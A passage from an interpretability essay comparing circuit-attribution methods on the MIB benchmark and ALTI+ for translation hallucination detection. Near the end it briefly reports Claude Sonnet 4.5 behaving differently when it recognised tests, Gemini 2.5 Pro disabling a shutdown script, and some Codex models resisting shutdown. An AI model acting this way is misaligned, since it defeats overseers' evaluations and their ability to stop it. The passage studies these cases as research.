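Information flow routes did worse than every version of attribution patching in every row. The method beat random circuits in eight of the eleven rows, but by at least 0.1 in only five, though Mueller and colleagues describe it as significantly better than random circuits in most cases.

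On the "Mary and John" task, the method found a useful part of the circuit in GPT-2, the model on which Ferrando and Voita had validated it, but it did worse than random in Gemma and Llama. Its CPR on Llama was 0.09. A CPR below 0.25 is possible only if *f* is negative at some circuit sizes, so some of the method's circuits must have favoured "Mary" less than a model with nothing kept. The published CMD of 0.83 and CPR of 0.09 for Llama can't both be exact, because the two scores for the same circuits must add up to about 1 or more, and these add up to 0.92. On the benchmark's private test set, the CMD was 0.89 and the CPR was 0.11. Those scores are consistent with each other, but the method did no better there.

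Arithmetic was the exception. Information flow routes had a CMD of 0.22 and a CPR of 0.89. That CPR was higher than the 0.55 of counterfactual attribution patching but lower than the 0.99 of the version with integrated gradients. This may be because the arithmetic counterfactual changes both numbers, whereas the "Mary and John" counterfactual changes one name. If most of what the model computes differs between the two texts, the connections that matter overall will be more similar to those that matter for the contrast.

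Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, where they tried to improve circuits by combining the scores of several methods. They found information flow routes "clearly weaker" than attribution patching with integrated gradients. They left information flow routes out of their final entries and report no figures for them.

### A model with a planted circuit

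The benchmark also includes a small transformer that Mueller and colleagues trained to do the "Mary and John" task with a known circuit. It has six layers with four heads each. Because the right connections are known, a method can be scored without intervening in the model. The score is the probability that the method ranks a random connection inside the circuit above a random one outside it, so guessing should give about 0.5.

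Information flow routes scored 0.71 on this test. Attribution patching with integrated gradients between the two inputs, which had the best overall results on the rest of the benchmark, also scored 0.71. Another integrated-gradients version, which varies the activations of one layer at a time, scored 0.81.

This result suggests that ALTI's rule can identify a circuit under favourable conditions, but I would not put much weight on it. Random scores got 0.44, so gaps of a few hundredths mean little. Patching every connection exactly got only 0.28, which is worse than guessing, although the same method had the lowest CMD on GPT-2. The planted model is also unusual because it performs only one task. In a general language model, many large contributions keep the text fluent and have nothing to do with choosing "Mary", and a method that measures size will rank them highly.

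### Why information flow routes does badly on MIB

Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark favours methods that use the same counterfactuals as its tests. Ferrando and Voita designed information flow routes to find everything that contributes to a prediction, not what distinguishes it from a chosen alternative. The method's low scores may therefore show only that it measures something different from what the benchmark tests.

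Mean attribution patching, which doesn't use counterfactual text, had an average CMD of 0.19 over the eleven rows, compared with 0.08 for the counterfactual version and 0.61 for information flow routes. Giving up the counterfactual text therefore raised attribution patching's CMD by about a fifth of the gap between its counterfactual version and information flow routes. A large part of the remaining gap is probably because mean attribution patching still explains a particular difference between two logits, while information flow routes doesn't.

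On Qwen, patching each connection exactly gave a CMD of 0.49 on the "Mary and John" task, much worse than the gradient estimates of the same effect, so the benchmark isn't simply a test of resemblance to patching either. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor result. They used fewer examples because exact patching is so slow, and the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

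The way Mueller and colleagues adapted the method may explain another part of the gap. The original version treats the vector entering an attention block as one summand. The benchmark splits that vector into the outputs of all earlier components and scores each output by its closeness to the total. The shares going into any component still add up to 1, however little that component matters. In GPT-2 Small, 157 connections lead into the final logits (from the input, 144 heads and 12 feed-forward blocks), so their average share is 0.6%. The only connection into a first-layer head has a share of 100%.

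Because shares on such different scales can't be ranked together, Mueller and colleagues start from the logits and repeatedly add the highest-scored connection that touches the circuit so far. But this search will still tend to fill in the early layers, where shares are large, before it adds late connections that matter more. The original version has less of this problem because it splits every attention block into the same number of summands. Mondorf and colleagues used the same kind of search as Mueller and colleagues, so their result doesn't rule this explanation out. Nobody has yet run an equivalent test of the original algorithm with a separate graph for each prediction.

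### RelP: attribution patching with LRP's slopes

Arras and colleagues had suggested that LRP might locate important components better than ordinary gradients. RelP, short for relevance patching, puts this into practice. It uses the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with LRP's modified slopes:

RelP score = (original activation − counterfactual activation) × modified slope.

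RelP treats the attention weights as constants, as standard LRP does. It also halves the credit at products inside the feed-forward blocks. Computing the score takes only one backward pass.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied RelP to single neurons, the individual entries inside a feed-forward block. They used Llama-3.1 8B and four sets of subject-verb agreement sentences, such as "The secretaries near the cars have". They chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 other pairs, replacing the activations of all the remaining neurons with their averages. About 200 neurons, out of more than 450,000 at each token position, were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. Removing only those neurons almost eliminated the model's preference for the right verb. Integrated gradients needed more neurons for the same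 result and used ten backward passes.

RelP also worked without counterfactual sentences. Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment with zero in place of the counterfactual activation, and RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. This matters for the choice of ALTI, because one of the main attractions of information flow routes was that they don't need counterfactual sentences. RelP shares this advantage and still explains a particular output.

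The researchers then tested the neurons by changing their activations. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", RelP gave high scores to 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. For most questions in a set of 50 similar ones, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. Because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, these results show that RelP can find neurons that control the answer, but they don't show that most high-scoring neurons do.

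### Learning the scores: Matryoshka Attribution

Matryoshka Attribution learns its scores by intervening on the model thousands of times. Each component starts with a score of zero. At every training step, the method draws a random number *k* and lets the model keep the equivalent of *k* components. The share of its own activation that a component keeps is

share kept = σ(score + *c*),

where σ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and *c* is the constant that makes the shares add up to *k*. The rest comes from the counterfactual. With scores of 2, 0 and −2, three components keep 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 of their activations if *k* is 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 if *k* is 2. The order stays the same at every size, so each circuit contains the smaller ones, like a set of Russian dolls. The method then adjusts the scores to strengthen the model's preference for the right answer.

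To compare it with other methods, Arora and colleagues ranked whole components (attention heads, feed-forward blocks and the input) on MIB's tasks. The table also includes compactness, a measure they introduced, which is the proportion of examples in which the circuit still scores the right answer above the wrong one, averaged so that small circuits count much more than they do in CPR.

| Ranking whole components (higher is better) | CPR, average of 12 tasks | CPR, Mary and John, GPT-2 | CPR, Mary and John, Llama-3.1 | Compactness, average |
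|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| RelP | 0.72 | 0.25 | 1.11 | 0.26 |
| RelP with attention weights free to change | 0.85 | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 points | 0.82 | 1.29 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.52 | 0.47 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 1.40 | 1.88 | 0.43 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 | 1.83 | 2.22 | 0.48 |

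Gradient×input scored a CPR of 0.32 or less on seven of the twelve tasks, about the same as random circuits. With the counterfactual as its baseline, as here, it is the same as attribution patching, which did far better when Mueller and colleagues used it to rank connections. Feed-forward blocks may explain the difference, because Arora and colleagues found that the weaker gradient methods disagreed with Matryoshka Attribution mainly about those blocks, not attention heads. If a ranking puts one essential feed-forward block in the bottom half, every circuit drawn from the top half lacks it and may recover nothing. If the method ranks connections instead, a circuit can still include some of that block's connections.

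RelP also did much worse than its results on neurons suggested. The neuron paper, which has the same first author, describes it as the best attribution method on MIB, but here it came well behind AttnLRP. On GPT-2 it did no better than chance until the researchers let the slopes pass through the attention weights, which raised its CPR from 0.25 to 1.41. That fits the earlier argument that the second "John" matters because it redirects attention. But on Llama the same change lowered RelP's score from 1.11 to 0.41. AttnLRP, which treats attention in a third way, did well on both models.

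Matryoshka Attribution's advantage comes from training. Its first update gives, in expectation, the same ranking as a weighted form of integrated gradients, and with learning switched off its average CPR was 1.33, about the same as integrated gradients with ten points. The average rose to 2.06 after 500 training steps and 2.30 after 5,000. But users need counterfactual pairs and a separate training run for every task.

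Matryoshka Attribution had a much larger lead when it ranked connections. In September 2026 it was first on MIB's public leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. But a CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits favoured the right answer several times as strongly as the full model does. The same circuits would have a CMD of at least 4.6, far worse than random ones, because they don't behave like the full model. On compactness, the standard version averaged 0.83 for connections, and attribution patching with integrated gradients averaged 0.93. Someone who wants to know which connections can produce an answer has good reason to use Matryoshka Attribution. To reproduce the model's normal behaviour, they would have to train it for that goal instead, or use attribution patching with integrated gradients, which needs no training and has a CMD of 0.04 or less on the "Mary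 and John" task in all four models.

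## What use in applications has shown

Information flow routes did badly in most of MIB's intervention tests, but Ferrando and Voita had pointed to a different kind of evidence, ALTI's record in practical applications. They cited three studies that use ALTI+ to detect hallucinations in machine translation.

### How ALTI+ measures reliance on the source sentence

The translation models in these studies have an encoder, which turns the source sentence into vectors, and a decoder, which writes the translation one token at a time. Each decoder layer attends to the tokens already written (the target prefix) and, through cross-attention, to the encoder's vectors. A decoder can write fluent text from the prefix alone, but that text may have nothing to do with the source. In an example from Dale and colleagues, a model translates a sentence about a marvellous view from a window as "The staff were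 very friendly and helpful".

In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) developed ALTI+ to divide the credit for each translated token between the source and the prefix. After cross-attention, the vector at a decoder position is the sum of a residual vector, which carries information from the prefix, and one vector for each source position. ALTI+ applies the proximity rule to this sum, divides the residual's share among the prefix tokens, and multiplies the shares through the layers as ALTI does.

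If cross-attention supplies 30% of the vector in each layer of a two-layer decoder, the source share at every position is 0.3 after the first layer. In the second layer, the source supplies 0.3 directly and another 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 through the vectors from the first layer, for a total of 0.51. The other 0.49 comes from the prefix.

A low average source share across the translated tokens suggests that the model relied mainly on the words it had already generated. Like ALTI, ALTI+ does not account for the output layer.

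### Induced hallucinations

Natural hallucinations are rare, so Ferrando and colleagues induced them by adding an unknown-word token to the target prefix of a six-layer German-English model they had trained. They counted a translation as a hallucination if its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, was at least 20 without the extra token and at most 3 with it. The source sentence's share of the credit was much lower in the hallucinations. However, the added token was part of the prefix, so it may have directly increased the prefix's share.

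Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*. They collected 2,200 English-Chinese hallucinations by misspelling or capitalising words in the source sentence, or inserting a token at its start. Using LRP, they found that the source's share of the contributions was about 0.1 higher in the hallucinations than in the normal translations of the same sentences. The two studies used different attribution methods and different disturbances, and either difference could explain the conflict. But a low source share is not a reliable sign of every kind of hallucination.

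### Natural hallucinations in German-English translation

Dale and colleagues (2022) tested ALTI+ on hallucinations that a model had produced without any interference. They used an existing set of 3,415 German-English translations, of which annotators had marked 323 as hallucinations and 1,044 as less serious errors. Ten earlier detection methods had picked the set from 1.8 million translations, so it leaves out any hallucination that all ten missed.

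The table compares ALTI+ with the model's own average log-probability for its translation and with three outside models. COMET-QE estimates translation quality, LaBSE measures how similar two sentences in different languages are in meaning, and XNLI predicts whether each sentence follows from the other. The figures are precision at 90% recall, which is the share of flagged translations that are hallucinations when a detector flags enough to catch 90% of all hallucinations. The source supports nothing in a "fully detached" hallucination.

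| Precision at 90% recall | All hallucinations | Fully detached only |
|---|---|---|
| Model's log-probability | 13.9% | 31.0% |
| ALTI+ | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| COMET-QE | 14.2% | 6.0% |
| LaBSE | 25.9% | 70.3% |
| XNLI | 24.1% | 60.4% |

On fully detached hallucinations, ALTI+ had more than twice the precision of the log-probability and nearly matched LaBSE. On hallucinations in general, it was no better than the log-probability. Catching 90% of them with ALTI+ would require flagging about 2,300 of the 3,415 translations, compared with about 1,100 for LaBSE. Dale and colleagues suggest that averaging explains this weaker result. If a model invents only the second half of a sentence, the well-founded first half raises the average.

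They then used the same scores to repair translations. For each sentence, they generated ten alternative translations with parts of the network randomly switched off and kept the one with the highest source share. Three annotators compared the results on 200 sentences, most of which the model had originally translated with hallucinations.

| Human judgement of 200 translations | Hallucinations | Correct |
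|---|---|---|
| Original translation | 53% | 20% |
| Chosen by ALTI+ | 22% | 49% |
| Chosen by COMET-QE | 22% | 54% |
| Chosen by LaBSE | 16% | 56% |

ALTI+ removed as many hallucinations as COMET-QE without needing a second model, while LaBSE did significantly better than ALTI+ on both measures. But the annotators did not judge a random choice from the ten alternatives. Many of the originals were unusually bad, so translating them again would probably have improved the results whichever method made the choice. ALTI+ was also of little use for ranking good translations. On sentences the model had translated correctly the first time, choosing by source share lowered an automatic quality score from 0.27 to 0.25, while LaBSE raised it to 0.39.

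### HalOmi: more languages and omissions

A year later, mostly the same researchers found that the German-English result did not generalize well to other languages. For HalOmi, Dale and colleagues had professional translators label 144 to 197 translations in each of 18 directions, all produced by the smallest version of the multilingual model NLLB-200. The labels also covered omissions, where a translation leaves out part of the source.

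The researchers added a second version of the ALTI+ score for omissions. It measures how much the translation used each source token, while the original measures how much each translated token drew on the source. They also induced a set of errors for comparison by weakening the model's cross-attention to 30% of its normal strength. The table shows how often each detector ranked two translations with different labels in the right order, averaged over the 18 directions, with 0.5 being chance.

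| | Natural hallucinations | Induced hallucinations | Natural omissions | Induced omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's log-probability | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| ALTI+, average per translated token | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| ALTI+, average per source token | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Unusual attention patterns | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| LaBSE | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
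| XNLI | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

ALTI+ was worse than the log-probability, which any translation model already computes, at detecting natural hallucinations, but better at detecting induced ones. The induced hallucinations came from weakening cross-attention, which cuts the decoder off from the source and so probably causes the kind of hallucination that ALTI+ detects best. Ferrando and colleagues' earlier test also relied on induced errors and may have been too favourable to ALTI+ for a similar reason.

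The per-source-token version of ALTI+ was the best detector of natural omissions, but the length of the translation may explain much of its success. Both versions of ALTI+ appear to start from the same table of contributions, with one row per translated token and one column per source token. The per-source-token version divides the table's total by the number of source tokens, and the other version divides it by the number of translated tokens. If so, the per-source-token score is the other score multiplied by the translation's length relative to the source. Dale and colleagues' examples fit this. When the model copies the one-word sentence "Kemet.", both scores are 0.69. When it drops the last clause of a longer text, the per-translated-token score is 0.56 and the per-source-token score is 0.29. The per-translated-token version did no better than chance at detecting omissions, so the improvement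 to 0.77 would have come from the length ratio. The study did not test the length ratio alone as a detector.

Results also varied a lot by language. Dale and colleagues report scores for each translation direction on a task that counts both hallucinations and omissions as errors. The per-translated-token version of ALTI+ scored 0.78 from Chinese to English, 0.52 from English to Chinese and 0.66 from German to English. It averaged 0.62 for languages with plenty of training data and 0.67 for Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba paired with English. XNLI's average fell from 0.79 in the first group to 0.52 in the second, presumably because its training data included little text in the second group's languages. ALTI+ avoids this weakness because it uses only the translation model. But the log-probability has the same advantage, with averages of 0.69 and 0.67, and the best outside model, BLASER 2.0-QE,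 averaged 0.85 and 0.79.

### Using ALTI+ to measure hallucination rates

In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro and colleagues used ALTI+ to find detached hallucinations in over 100 translation directions. They studied three sizes of the multilingual model M2M-100 and SMaLL100, a smaller model trained to imitate the largest one. They flagged a translation as a candidate if its source share was below the 0.02nd percentile for translations between well-resourced languages, then discarded candidates that LaBSE or another quality model scored highly. A separate rule caught translations that repeated the same phrase.

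For languages with little training data, the average hallucination rate was 15% for the smallest M2M model, 11% for the largest and 2% for SMaLL100. The study shows that researchers can apply ALTI+ on a large scale, but it doesn't further test the method's accuracy. Guerreiro and colleagues cite the 2022 results on German-English to support their choice of detector. HalOmi has since shown that those results don't carry over reliably to other language pairs, and a threshold set on well-resourced languages may be too strict or too lax for others.

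ALTI+ also gave SMaLL100 higher source shares than the other models, and Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that SMaLL100's design makes it rely more on the source. However, SMaLL100 receives the target-language code through the encoder instead of the decoder, so any credit for that code may count as source credit, even if the model uses the source sentence no more than the others do. SMaLL100's lower hallucination rate makes their explanation plausible, but that rate also depends partly on ALTI+.

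### Detectors built on LRP and attention

Xu and colleagues found that the total source share did not identify induced hallucinations, but two other patterns in the LRP attributions did. In a hallucination, the attribution tends to stay on the same few source tokens, often near the beginning of the sentence, whereas in a normal translation it moves from one part of the source to another as the decoder writes. Xu and colleagues trained a small network to detect hallucinations from these patterns, using about 1,000 induced examples, and tested it on natural ones.

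| Probability of ranking a hallucination above another translation | German-English | English-Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Same patterns computed from attention weights | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| LRP without the measure of how much the credit moves | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| COMET-QE | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| LASER, a sentence-similarity model | 0.90 | 0.75 |

LRP was far better than attention weights at the same task, and HalOmi's attention-based detector was close to chance on hallucinations. These applications give good reason to prefer ALTI+ or LRP to raw attention. They are much weaker evidence about which of the two is better. Xu and colleagues did not test ALTI+, and Dale and colleagues did not test LRP. The two studies' figures also aren't comparable, because they come from different models and different selections of translations.

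Xu and colleagues also tried their detector on 10,000 ordinary news sentences, where hallucinations were much rarer. Of the 20 translations it ranked most suspicious, nine were hallucinations. When they required LRP and LASER to agree, they found nine hallucinations with 89% precision. An attribution score may be most useful alongside an outside model that makes different mistakes.

### What the translation results validate

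Most of these studies test whether the source tokens' share of the contributions, averaged over a translation, falls when the model hallucinates. This average can be right even when the individual scores are wrong. If three source tokens really contributed 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to a translated word, a method that scored them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would rank them in reverse, but the source share would still be 0.6 and the detector would work just as well. Such errors would matter for information flow routes, which relies on the individual scores, and human labels on translations cannot show which components mattered.

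HalOmi, by Dale and colleagues, also tested how well scores identify the individual words that were hallucinated or omitted. Contributions from ALTI+ did better than log-probabilities, and combining the two did better still. The comparison included a form of erasure, which measures how much a word's log-probability falls when the model receives an empty source sentence. These word-level results are stronger evidence than the sentence-level ones, although each score still adds up or selects contributions across the whole network.

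The other result concerns a single layer. Ferrando and colleagues compared cross-attention shares with human judgements of which German word corresponds to which English word in 508 sentence pairs. The alignment error rate was 38.8% for the proximity rule, 41.4% for vector length and 47.7% for attention weights. Of the results from these applications, this one comes closest to testing the local scores that information flow routes uses. But it is a measure of plausibility, and as they point out, a faithful explanation need not look like a human alignment. They also added up the attention heads before scoring them, which information flow routes does not do.

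The type of model matters too. In an encoder-decoder model, source information can reach the decoder only through cross-attention, so the architecture separates the source from the prefix. GPT-2 and Llama process the prompt and their own output with the same attention heads, so ALTI's tendency to attribute predictions to the first tokens of a text could distort the relative contributions it assigns to the prompt and the output.

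### ALTI-Logit and erasure in document translation

Mohammed and Niculae (2024), in *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?*, applied ALTI-Logit to decoder-only translators, which are closer to the models that Ferrando and Voita studied. They wanted to know whether language models use earlier sentences to translate an ambiguous pronoun. The German word for "it", for example, depends on the gender of the noun that "it" refers to, which may be in an earlier sentence. They ran both ALTI-Logit and erasure, because attribution methods often disagree, on about 2,000 examples with five models. For each method, they measured the share of the total score that went to the noun when the model was about to write the correct pronoun.

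Under both methods, the noun received its lowest shares in EuroLLM-9B and TowerInstruct 7B, the best translators of the five models. Mohammed and Niculae found no other clear pattern across the models. They conclude that translation models need training that teaches them to focus on the relevant context.

Their other experiment suggests a different conclusion about EuroLLM. They replaced the noun with one of a different gender and measured how often the model still produced the original pronoun. The table shows how much accuracy fell for the same five models.

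| Fall in pronoun accuracy, in percentage points | English-German | English-French |
|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B | 7.8 | 11.3 |
| ALMA 7B | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Llama-2 7B | 4.0 | 9.2 |
| TowerBase 7B | 3.8 | 9.6 |
| TowerInstruct 7B | 3.6 | 10.2 |

EuroLLM's accuracy fell the most in both languages, so its pronouns seem to have depended on the noun more than the other models' did, although both attribution methods gave the noun a low share of the total score. The experiments differed, though, as the replacement test used five earlier sentences instead of two and let the models write freely. A share can also be low because other words scored highly. Still, the results show that agreement between two attribution methods doesn't guarantee that they have ranked models correctly by how much they depend on a word.

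Mohammed and Niculae also describe a 2024 study by Zaranis and colleagues, who used ALTI to examine translation models that receive a few worked examples in the prompt. The study found that the source sentences in those examples contributed more than their translations, and that contributions depended on position. Because ALTI is biased towards early tokens, the finding about position would need to be checked by intervention.

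### Applications to newer language models

The idea behind ALTI+ applies most directly to models that answer questions from retrieved documents. *LRP4RAG* (2024) applied it to decoder-only Llama models, using LRP instead of ALTI to measure how much their answers drew on the documents. Hallucinated answers had lower scores, so a simple threshold on the average score could flag suspect answers, though it worked less well for the 13-billion-parameter model than for the 7-billion-parameter one.

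Hallucinations have also changed. When Guerreiro and colleagues tested ChatGPT in 2023, its hallucinations were mostly translations into the wrong language, extra text or failed attempts to translate. A translation into the wrong language can draw on every word of the source, so checking for a low source share might miss it. Guerreiro and colleagues could not test this with ALTI+, which needs access to a model's internal vectors. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) was partly inspired by ALTI+'s cross-attention contributions in its approach to detecting hallucinations in translations by language models. According to Slator's *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation*, researchers at Alibaba warned in October 2025 that many current models have hallucination rates near zero on existing benchmarks, which hides remaining failures. A detector's results on older translation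 models may therefore be of little use in predicting how it would do on current ones.

Attribution scores are also used in training. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) traces the flow of attention from the question through a model's reasoning to its answer, then gives the tokens that carry the most flow more weight in reinforcement learning. To check the scores, the researchers disturbed 20% of the reasoning tokens. On one measure, the effect on the outcome was 45.9% when they disturbed the tokens with the most flow and 14.9% when they disturbed those with the least. The method uses attention weights instead of ALTI's proximity rule, so these results aren't evidence for ALTI. FlashTrace does apply that rule to long reasoning, but the evidence for it comes from deletion and recovery tests.

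## When ease of use and a track record are enough

Many people choose attribution methods for the same reasons Ferrando and Voita gave for choosing ALTI. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked practitioners what they do when two methods explain the same prediction differently. Of the 14 who had run into this at work, seven followed personal rules of thumb, such as favoring methods that were easy to implement, recently published or well documented. Five had no way to decide. Only two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model.

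Four arguments support using an attribution method before anyone has fully validated it, and each is partly true. First, every test of faithfulness is open to dispute, so there may never be a decisive one. Second, a method's success at a task is evidence that its scores are sound. Third, simple code has fewer places for mistakes. Fourth, methods that need little compute make it possible to run studies that would be impractical with methods that need more. How far these arguments justify using a method depends on what the user does with its scores.

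### Every test of faithfulness is open to dispute

Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind existing tests, all doubtful. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. This is hard to accept for component attribution, because two networks can reach the same answers using different attention heads. The second is that a model reasons similarly whenever it gives similar outputs for similar inputs. The third, which deletion tests depend on, is that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest. This is false when two sentences state the same fact.

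Jacovi and Goldberg also think it is unproductive to keep using counterexamples to prove methods unfaithful. Every explanation is an approximation, so a determined critic will always find a counterexample. They would rather establish when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful.

If faithfulness is a matter of degree, an imperfect method can be good enough, but only after someone has measured how faithful it is for the model and task in question. How much error is acceptable depends on the user. Suppose the scores predict that masking a word will lower a logit by 2.0, and the logit actually falls by 1.7. That error of 0.3 is acceptable to a user who can tolerate errors of 0.5, but not to one who needs them below 0.1. Madsen and colleagues argue that methods applied after training can meet such a standard but can't guarantee it.

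The lack of an undisputed test would matter less if attribution methods usually agreed. Krishna and colleagues compared six of them, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, on an LSTM that sorts news articles by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of each method's top 11 words had the same place in both rankings.

This measure is very strict. The rankings "Mary, John, store" and "John, store, Mary" contain the same words, but no word has the same place in both. On a looser measure, the share of top words in common, plain gradients and gradient×input reached 0.61. Methods can also disagree because they answer different questions, as they did for the function min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂). The results therefore don't show that most of the methods were wrong, but they do show that the choice of method can change the answer. A researcher who chooses a method for convenience may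 affect the conclusion without realising it.

People who have no test they trust may judge explanations by how plausible they seem. In another part of the study, 25 people compared explanations of a model that predicts reoffending. When they thought two explanations disagreed, they chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option and gradient×input in 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave were that one explanation fitted their intuition better, which is not evidence that it is faithful.

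*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and checking a model. It also proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them, although two methods can agree and both be wrong. Running a second method, as Mohammed and Niculae did, is an easy precaution, but it can't replace testing what the output depends on.

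### Success at a task is evidence

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in December 2025, argues in detail for judging methods by their results. The team had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It now measures its progress on "proxy tasks", tasks with a measurable outcome that stand in for a larger aim. One example is extracting a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model.

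The team made this change partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned collection. The researchers spent much of 2024 on this technique, and for a long time they judged it by how accurately a small number of features could reproduce the activations. They say they learned little from these measurements because nobody knew how much error was acceptable. They learned more by trying the features on tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on the features to handle unfamiliar data better, but this mostly turned out to be false.

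Advocates of simple methods have their best example in Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%, but it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

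Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while also doing some basic science.

Neither team argues for trusting every method with a good record. Google DeepMind asks whether success on the task would show progress towards the larger goal, recommends comparing new methods with simple baselines, and warns against optimising too hard for a proxy. For example, a lie detector that reacts only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

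ALTI's track record in translation does not meet this standard as evidence for information flow routes, because it concerns a different quantity in a different type of model. A method may also succeed by tracking an easier signal that happens to accompany the right answer. ALTI+, for example, may have detected omissions by tracking translation length.

A successful intervention may work for the wrong reason. The vector that Anthropic subtracted might have contained concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda and colleagues don't think this happened, but they say researchers need to check.

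A published record may also leave out failures. Suppose 20 teams try a useless method, and each has a 5% chance of getting a good result by luck. The chance that at least one team succeeds is 64%, and if only successful teams publish, readers will see only successes. A commenter under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thanked Nanda for writing openly about the change of direction because "Most people pivot quietly."

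The track record was also less independent than it might appear, because Voita co-wrote two of the three translation studies that Ferrando and Voita cited. But one of those two, HalOmi, reported many of ALTI+'s weaknesses, so the researchers did not publish only their successes.

### Simple code has fewer places for mistakes

Nanda and colleagues report that each added layer of complexity brings another setting, more code and "more places for bugs". Extra settings also give researchers more chances to fool themselves. If a method has two settings with five possible values each, a researcher can try all 25 versions and may keep the one with the most appealing result. The information flow routes method has only one setting to choose, a threshold.

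However, correct code only guarantees that the computer follows the formula. A correct implementation of information flow routes still gives the same routes for "Mary" as for "John". Checkable results may also matter more than short code. A programmer can catch some mistakes in LRP by checking whether the scores add up to the logit, but ALTI's shares add up to 1 even when they are wrong.

Which method is simplest also depends on the software available. Google DeepMind recommends starting with whatever is quick to try, which can include sophisticated tools that a researcher already has running. AttnLRP may be the simplest option for someone using a model that LXT supports.

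The team is also willing to use complicated methods if simpler ones have failed and the complicated ones do better on the task. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, give a recent example, an improved version of Anthropic's Jacobian lens. The original lens uses averaged gradients to read out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. The improved version sorts the activations into clusters, computes a separate average for each, learns how much weight to give each cluster, and uses LRP in the backward passes. In their preliminary evaluations, it found the intermediate facts the model used in its reasoning more reliably than the original did. The additions made the method harder to build but no harder to use, because the result is still a single matrix for each layer.

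### Cheap methods allow larger studies

Ferrando and Voita's method takes little compute, so they could use it to study Llama 2-7B on ordinary text. For each token, they recorded the importance of every attention head and feed-forward block, then plotted tokens with similar patterns close together. Function words clustered by part of speech, while most content words were mixed together. The first pieces of words were clearly separate from later pieces. The patterns depended more on the token the model had just read than on the one that came next.

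Patching would have been impractical for a study like this, but gradient-based methods have weakened the practical case for information flow routes. AttnLRP can be faster, and RelP doesn't need counterfactual sentences either. Information flow routes still has an advantage for studying every position in a text, because one forward pass supplies all the vectors it needs. A gradient-based method needs a separate backward pass for each prediction, or about 25,000 passes for 1,000 sentences of 25 tokens. That is much more computation, but still realistic for a model of this size.

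A larger study also doesn't correct a biased method. Averaging over 1,000 sentences removes random variation, but if a method credits feed-forward blocks with twice their actual contribution, it will do so in every sentence. The study may have found that patterns depend less on the next token partly because ALTI's formula doesn't use that token. Ferrando and Voita instead suggest that the lower layers process their input in a generic way. Both explanations could be true, and repeating the study on more text wouldn't show how much each contributes.

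### Generating hypotheses

A method needs the least validation when researchers use its scores only to choose what to test next. If testing confirms one in ten of the method's suggestions but only one in a hundred random guesses, the method cuts the number of tests needed per finding by 90%. Researchers only need to know that the suggestions are right often enough to justify the work, and that someone will test them.

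Nanda and colleagues describe an investigation into why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied. Written reasoning isn't always a faithful account of what a model did, but here it didn't need to be, because the prompt change tested the explanation. They also mention that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

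The Llama 2 study can play the same role. Ferrando and Voita identified attention heads that seemed to merge the pieces of a word. A researcher could test this by switching those heads off and checking whether the model gets worse at handling words split into several tokens but not single-token words. If nobody runs such tests, later papers may cite the suggestion as an established fact.

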